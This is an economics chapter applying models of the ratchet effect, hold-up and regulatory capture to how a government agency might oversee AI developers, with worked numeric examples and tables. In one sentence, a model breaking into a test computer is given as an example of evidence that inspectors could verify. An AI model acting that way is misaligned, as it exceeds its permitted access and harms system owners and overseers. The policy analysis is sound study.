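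Weitzman took the planner's rule for raising targets as given. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, instead let the planner choose a new scheme each period, using what it has learned. A productive firm then needs a good reason to reveal that it is productive. Freixas and colleagues found that the planner may pay a higher bonus in the first period than it would if there were no second, giving up some efficiency early on to learn which type of firm it faces.

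The utility from the Baron–Myerson example shows how much a firm can lose by reporting its cost honestly. Its customers buy 10 − p million units at a price of p dollars, its unit cost is equally likely to be $2 or $4, and the regulator cares only about consumers. The best one-period menu lets the firm either charge $2 and receive $8 million, or charge $6 and pay $8 million. Suppose the firm operates for two periods at the same unit cost, and a dollar in the second period is worth d dollars in the first. As in Armstrong and Sappington's version, the regulator keeps the menu's prices in the first period but sets the second-period terms only when that period begins.

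If the firm's first choice reveals its cost, the regulator will set the second price equal to that cost and leave no rent. A low-cost firm that pretends to have high costs therefore faces a price of $4 in the second period and earns $2 on each of 6 million units, or $12 million. Pretending also brings it $8 million in the first period, so the regulator must pay it 8 + 12d million dollars at the start to reveal its true cost, which is $14 million if d is 0.5. A regulator that could promise to repeat the one-period menu would pay the equivalent of only $12 million, so the low-cost firm gains from the regulator's inability to commit.

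The larger payment may also attract a high-cost firm, which can take the $2 option, collect the payment and shut down before the second period. Laffont and Tirole named this strategy "take the money and run". The firm loses $16 million on its 8 million units but receives 8 + 12d million dollars, so it profits if d is above 2/3.

Above that level, the regulator can still separate the two types by making the options more different. If d is 1, the best prices for this are $1 for a low-cost firm and $7 for a high-cost one. The low-cost firm sells 9 million units below cost and receives $27 million, which is what a high-cost firm would lose by imitating it. Alternatively, the regulator can set a price of $4 for both types in the first period, learn nothing, and offer the usual menu in the second.

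### Changes that both sides want

A long-term contract can stop the regulator from taking away a low-cost firm's rent, but the two sides can still agree to change it. Suppose the firm has reported high costs and the contract requires it to charge $6 and pay $8 million in tax again in the second period. Consumers and taxpayers would receive a total of $16 million. If the regulator instead offers a price of $4 and no tax, they would receive $18 million and the firm would still break even, so both sides would accept the change.

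A low-cost firm foresees this price cut and again expects $12 million from hiding its costs. *Contract renegotiation in models of asymmetric information* describes the same conflict in an insurance contract. Changing the contract can help both parties at the time, but expecting the change weakens the incentive to be honest beforehand.

The long contract's one remaining advantage is that the regulator can spread its payments. It can promise the firm $8 million in the first period and $12 million in the second for supplying at $2 in each. A high-cost firm would lose money in each period, so it cannot profit by taking the first payment and quitting. The table gives expected welfare over both periods in millions of dollars. The weight d can exceed 1 if the second period is longer than the first.

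| Weight on second period (d) | Regulator can commit fully | Long contract, open to renegotiation | Separate one-period contracts, types revealed at once | Separate one-period contracts, one price at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 28 |
| 1 | 40 | 39 | 38.5 | 38 |
| 1.25 | 45 | 43.8 | 42.2 | 43 |

In the last row, a regulator limited to one-period contracts does better by learning nothing at first than by separating the types. Armstrong and Sappington find that when the future matters enough, the best policy is between these two, and the two types choose the same price some of the time.

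The regulator loses less than 5 percent compared with full commitment if it picks the better policy open to it in each row. But separating types becomes harder when there are many of them. Laffont and Tirole proved that if a firm's efficiency can lie anywhere in a range, no first-period scheme gets every type to reveal itself. In the earlier cost-sharing example, a project costs between $2 million and $3 million before any effort to save money. A firm at $2.5 million could produce the same accounts as a firm at $2.51 million. This would lower its first-period profit by only about $60, because a small departure from a firm's best choice barely reduces its profit. The regulator would then overestimate the firm's costs by $10,000 in the second period, and the firm would gain almost that much.

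The regulator could try to offset this by paying about $10,000 more for accounts that look slightly better. Slightly less efficient firms would then improve their accounts, take the payment and quit. Many types of firm therefore end up with the same cost target. Laffont and Tirole conclude that the government can offer only weak incentives.

### Standards that change with every model

Laffont and Tirole assume that a regulator cannot commit, mainly because one government cannot bind the next. AI developers already have reason to take this seriously, because the American administration revoked a testing requirement in January 2025, then brought back similar testing on a voluntary basis in June 2026.

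The ratchet effect also depends on how soon the next review comes. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a payment due within four years is worth more than two thirds of its face value today. Developers release new models within months of each other, so d is close to 1 for them, and higher if one review affects several later models.

Suppose an agency requires models to refuse 95 percent of dangerous requests. A developer could reach 99 percent by spending another $1 million, and the better score would bring in $3 million of business. But if the agency would respond by requiring 99 percent, and meeting that rule would add $5 million to the cost of the next model, the developer is better off staying at 95 percent.

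However, part of a developer's type (its private information) changes with each new model, which weakens the ratchet effect. If the hazards of one generation are a poor guide to those of the next, a developer loses little by revealing them. But its testing staff and software carry over, so what it reveals about the cost of testing stays useful to the agency for longer. The ratchet effect should therefore discourage developers more from showing how cheaply they can test than from reporting a hazard specific to one model.

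A developer can mislead the agency even if it knows no more than the agency at the outset. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* studies a job whose difficulty neither the worker nor the employer knows. If the worker secretly puts in less effort, the employer sees a poor result, thinks the job is hard, and offers easier terms later. An agency that judges a new kind of safety test by one developer's first attempt could make the same mistake.

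### Investment that a tighter rule would make worthless

A firm may also choose not to become more efficient. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a firm that can pay for technology that will lower its future costs. Once the firm has spent the money, the regulator is tempted to tighten the rules and take the savings. Economists call this a hold-up problem, and it is most serious in industries that depend on long-lived investments, such as electricity.

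Suppose a developer plans to release two models, and the agency requires four weeks of testing for each. Each week of testing costs the developer $2 million, but it could spend $5 million on automated tools that would halve the weekly cost. If the rule stays the same, the tools save $4 million on each model, so the developer buys them.

Now suppose the agency wants eight weeks of testing whenever a week costs only $1 million. After the developer has bought the tools, the agency doubles the requirement for the second model, so testing that model costs $8 million, as it would have without the tools. The tools have saved $4 million in all, which is less than their price. A developer that expects this will not buy them, and the agency gets four weeks of testing for each model.

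The agency does better if it can promise to ask for no more than six weeks. The tools then save $4 million on the first model and $2 million on the second, so the developer buys them and the agency gets two extra weeks. But once the tools are in place, the agency would prefer eight weeks, so the promise works only if the developer believes the agency will keep it.

### Fixed review dates and limits written into law

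An agency can make such a promise believable by reviewing its rules rarely. Suppose that, just after a review, a developer can spend $3 million on an improvement that will save it $1 million a quarter for three years. At the next review, the agency will raise the testing standard until the extra testing uses up the saving. With quarterly reviews, the developer would keep only $1 million, so it would not make the improvement. With annual reviews, it would keep $4 million and go ahead, and the public would get the other $8 million as extra testing.

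While the regulator waits to review the standard, models change and the standard becomes outdated. Suppose the harm per quarter rises by $200,000 with each quarter since the last review. Annual reviews then cause $3.6 million of harm over the three years, less than the $8 million of extra testing. If the harm rises by $500,000 instead, the total is $9 million and quarterly reviews are better, even though the developer makes no improvement.

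Annual reviews also fail if firms don't expect the agency to wait for them, because, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes, a firm has no reason to make savings that it expects to trigger an early review. A limit in a statute is harder to change than one an agency sets. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model by the number of operations used to train it, and the state's technology department can only recommend changes to that definition. The EU AI Act also sets a computing threshold but lets the European Commission amend it without a new act. The European approach gives developers less certainty but allows faster correction if they learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing.

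Armstrong and Sappington conclude that welfare may rise if a regulator that cannot commit is denied information. If the regulator cannot see a cost reduction immediately, the firm keeps more of the benefit and so works harder to reduce costs. With a water company, the drawback is that customers pay higher bills. With an AI developer, the same records might show both that testing is cheap and that a model is dangerous, so keeping them from the regulator could do far more harm.

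An agency could instead see everything but restrict how it uses what it learns. It would wait until the annual review to act on evidence that testing has become cheaper, but could tighten the rule at once if it found evidence of a new danger. The agency would be tempted to describe every change as urgent, so a court or another agency would have to check that the danger was real.

### Why a supervisor may stay silent

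Even a government that keeps its promises needs someone to inform it about the firm. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), the working paper behind a 1986 article, added a supervisor between the principal and the agent, like a foreman between a shop owner and a worker. In regulation, the legislature is the principal, the agency is the supervisor and the firm is the agent.

Suppose the foreman inspects a sample of the worker's output and tells the owner how many pieces are faulty. If the foreman earns a fixed wage and nobody can offer him anything else, he has no reason to lie. The owner can then base the worker's pay on the report.

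Suppose a bad report costs the worker $100. The worker will pay the foreman up to $100 to change it, and a bribe of $50, for example, leaves both better off. The owner could try to outbid the worker by rewarding reports of faults, but a foreman who can forge evidence would then invent faults. If the owner can observe nothing else about quality, the foreman's reports are worthless, and the owner has no reason to employ him.

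Tirole used this result to explain some familiar features of bureaucracy. Impersonal rules leave the supervisor with fewer favours to sell. Short relationships give the two sides less time to build trust and exchange favours, which may be why some governments move civil servants between posts. But rules ignore some of what the supervisor knows, and each new official has to learn the job.

### Rewarding evidence and shrinking the rent

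Laffont and Tirole applied the three-level model to regulation in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988; final version 1991). In their model, the agency sometimes finds hard evidence about the firm's costs. It can hide this evidence but not forge it, so rewards are useful again because the agency cannot earn them by inventing findings.

Armstrong and Sappington adapt the model to a utility like the one in the running example. Suppose that when the firm has low costs, the agency finds proof of this half the time. If it reveals the proof, the legislature sets the price at $2 and the firm earns no rent. If the agency reports nothing, the chance that the firm has low costs falls from one half to one third. The best price for a high-cost firm is then $5, which leaves a low-cost firm with $10 million of rent.

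The firm would therefore pay up to $10 million for the agency's silence. Laffont and Tirole note that outright bribes are uncommon and list other means of influence, such as later jobs, personal friendships, holding back public criticism, and campaign contributions to politicians with power over the agency. These are less efficient than cash. If each dollar of benefit to the officials costs the firm $2, the firm can offer them benefits worth at most $5 million. The legislature can match this by paying the agency $5 million whenever the agency reveals proof of low costs.

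The legislature can also reduce what the firm has to protect, by raising the price for a high-cost firm. Suppose it raises that price just enough to cut sales by 1 million units. A low-cost firm's rent falls by $2 million, and the reward needed to outbid it falls by $1 million. The agency has no evidence against a low-cost firm one quarter of the time and has evidence another quarter of the time, so the expected saving is 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = $0.75 million. The firm has high costs half the time, and society then loses the gap between price and cost on each unit. The gain and the loss balance when

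0.5(p − 4) = 0.75,

which gives a price of $5.50. The table compares the policies, with all sums except prices in millions of dollars.

| Policy | Price for a high-cost firm | Low-cost firm's rent without evidence | Reward for evidence | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency that nobody can influence | $5 | 10 | 0 | 22.25 |
| Reward only | $5 | 10 | 5 | 21.00 |
| Reward and smaller rent | $5.50 | 9 | 4.5 | 21.06 |
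| No reward, so the agency hides its evidence | $6 | 8 | 0 | 20.00 |

Most of the gain comes from the reward, and the higher price adds only $60,000. Making influence more expensive helps much more. If stricter rules on gifts and later jobs meant that each dollar of benefit cost the firm $4 instead of $2, the reward could fall to about $2.4 million and expected welfare would rise to $21.64 million. If each dollar of benefit cost the firm only $1, outbidding the firm would cost as much as the evidence was worth, and welfare would be $20 million with or without the reward.

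In Laffont and Tirole's own model, where the firm can also cut costs through effort, the legislature shrinks the rent by reimbursing more of an inefficient firm's costs. Weak incentives to cut costs may therefore be a sensible defence against capture. They also leave an efficient firm with less rent than it would have if nobody could influence the agency.

Groups other than the firm may also want the agency to stay silent. Laffont and Tirole consider residents who suffer from a factory's pollution and want it to produce less. When the legislature cannot tell whether the factory is efficient, it lets an inefficient one produce less than it would with full information. The residents therefore gain if the agency hides proof that the factory is inefficient, while the firm gains if the agency hides proof that the factory is efficient. In the model, the two groups' influence does not cancel out.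 Better-organised residents even raise the firm's rent, though this result assumes that the government cannot close the factory. Similarly, if doubt about an AI model led to tighter limits, a group that wanted fewer releases would benefit from the agency's silence.

### The sums at stake in AI

The rewards in this model look impractical for frontier AI, because they would be larger than any government is likely to pay its officials. If evidence of a dangerous flaw would block a release worth $1 billion, and the developer must spend $2 to give an official $1 of benefit, the legislature would need to offer the official $500 million to report the evidence.

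Lowering the stakes of each decision is more practical. If proof of a flaw led to a one-month delay that cost the developer $5 million, a reward of $2.5 million would be enough. Sharing the evidence also helps, because a developer that wants to suppress it must then win over everyone who holds it. Armstrong and Sappington cite work in which a second, honest regulator can expose one that a firm has corrupted.

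Restricting the jobs officials can take after leaving a regulator makes them harder to influence, but it also makes recruitment harder. Laffont and Tirole quote a former American defence official who warned that officers who controlled contractors too strictly might damage their chances of a second career. They add that such restrictions do harm when industry has few people with the right expertise. AI evaluation is a small field, so a long ban on working for developers could deter many of the people an agency most needs.

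Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2006) show that paying officials to refuse bribes gives them a reason to extort, by threatening to report an innocent firm unless it pays. In their model, the best design may tolerate some bribery but never extortion, because a bribe still penalizes a guilty firm, while extortion punishes firms that behaved well. They conclude that the fight against corruption should start by making information hard, meaning that others can verify it. An AI agency could safely reward inspectors for a demonstration that outsiders can repeat, such as a model breaking into a test computer. Rewarding an inspector's opinion that a developer has a poor attitude to safety would be risky.

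A firm can also pay an official not to investigate. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model to cover such deals and find that the principal can ignore them when supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. This result applies better to an automated standard test than to an open-ended search, which an evaluator could narrow without producing any evidence that would need hiding.

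### Influence without a reward

In these models, an official who hides evidence knows what it means and expects something in return. In 2014, the legal scholar James Kwak described another way that industry can influence officials, which he called cultural capture. Writing about financial regulation, he argued that officials tend to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social circle. An official influenced this way may sincerely believe that the industry is right.

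A reward for evidence would do little here. Suppose a model behaves oddly in a test, and its developer's engineers, whom the official admires, say the test was faulty. If the official believes them, there is nothing to report. A ban on later jobs in the industry would not help either, unless it changed whom the agency hired and whom its staff spent time with. An agency could instead give critics from outside the industry a formal chance to challenge its conclusions before it decides.

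Cultural capture is hard to tell from justified agreement, because the engineers may be right about the test. The best check is to have another team with no ties to the developer repeat the test.

Firms can also influence an honest agency by controlling what it can learn. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the agency's chance of finding evidence depends on its budget, and the firm cannot change that chance. But outside evaluators of AI models depend on the developer for access. An evaluator that fears losing access may soften a harsh report so that it can keep learning about later models. It receives no favour in return and may believe it is serving the public. A legal right of access would remove the threat of losing it, although the evaluator might still need the developer's engineers to explain what it found.

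Laffont and Tirole acknowledge that their model also simplifies by assuming the legislature serves the public. If politicians want campaign money from the firm, they may reward the agency for silence or cut its budget when it finds too much.

### In-house experts or simple rules

A government that doubts its regulator's judgment can rely on a simple rule instead. Suppose one model in five is dangerous and a rule requires extra testing for every model. The testing always removes the danger, but the delay costs society $20 million for each safe model, or an average of $16 million across all models. The alternative is a team of experts that costs $2 million per model and orders extra testing only when it finds a danger. If a developer captures the team, the team never orders extra testing.

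| Harm from a dangerous model without extra testing | Share of dangerous models that honest experts find | Experts are better than the rule if the chance of capture is below |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | All | 70% |
| $100 million | Half | 40% |
| $1,000 million | All | 7% |
| $1,000 million | Half | Never |

Using the experts avoids delays, which justifies a fairly high risk of capture when the harms are moderate but not even a small one when they are severe.

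The table favors the rule by assuming that its testing always works. A rule written for one generation of models may miss the dangers of the next. In the third row, if the rule misses one danger in ten, the average cost of relying on it rises from $16 million to $36 million, and perfect experts are better as long as the chance of capture is below 17 percent. An agency without experts would also have to ask the developers what the rule should contain.

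It is also hard to decide how long the experts should serve. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Eric Maskin and Tirole argued in 2004 that the public should give long-serving experts wide discretion when decisions require great expertise. Where people can judge the results fairly quickly, they preferred politicians whom voters can remove. Decisions about rare catastrophes seem to call for long-serving experts, because voters may wait many years to see the results. Yet Tirole's work on hierarchies suggests moving officials regularly, before they form close ties with the firm. An agency could keep its experts for many years but change which developer each of them oversees.

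It could also let experts add requirements to a rule but never waive the basic ones. Suppose the rule misses one danger in ten, each dangerous model it misses does $1,000 million of harm, and honest experts would find half of those models. The average cost falls from $36 million to $28 million with honest experts, and rises to $38 million if a developer captures them. With this limit on their power, the experts are worth their fee unless the chance of capture exceeds 80 percent, because even a captured team cannot let a developer skip the basic tests.

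But the power to add requirements also makes developers hide how cheaply they can test. The legislature could let the experts add only requirements that address a danger they can demonstrate, and leave any change based on falling costs to the scheduled review.
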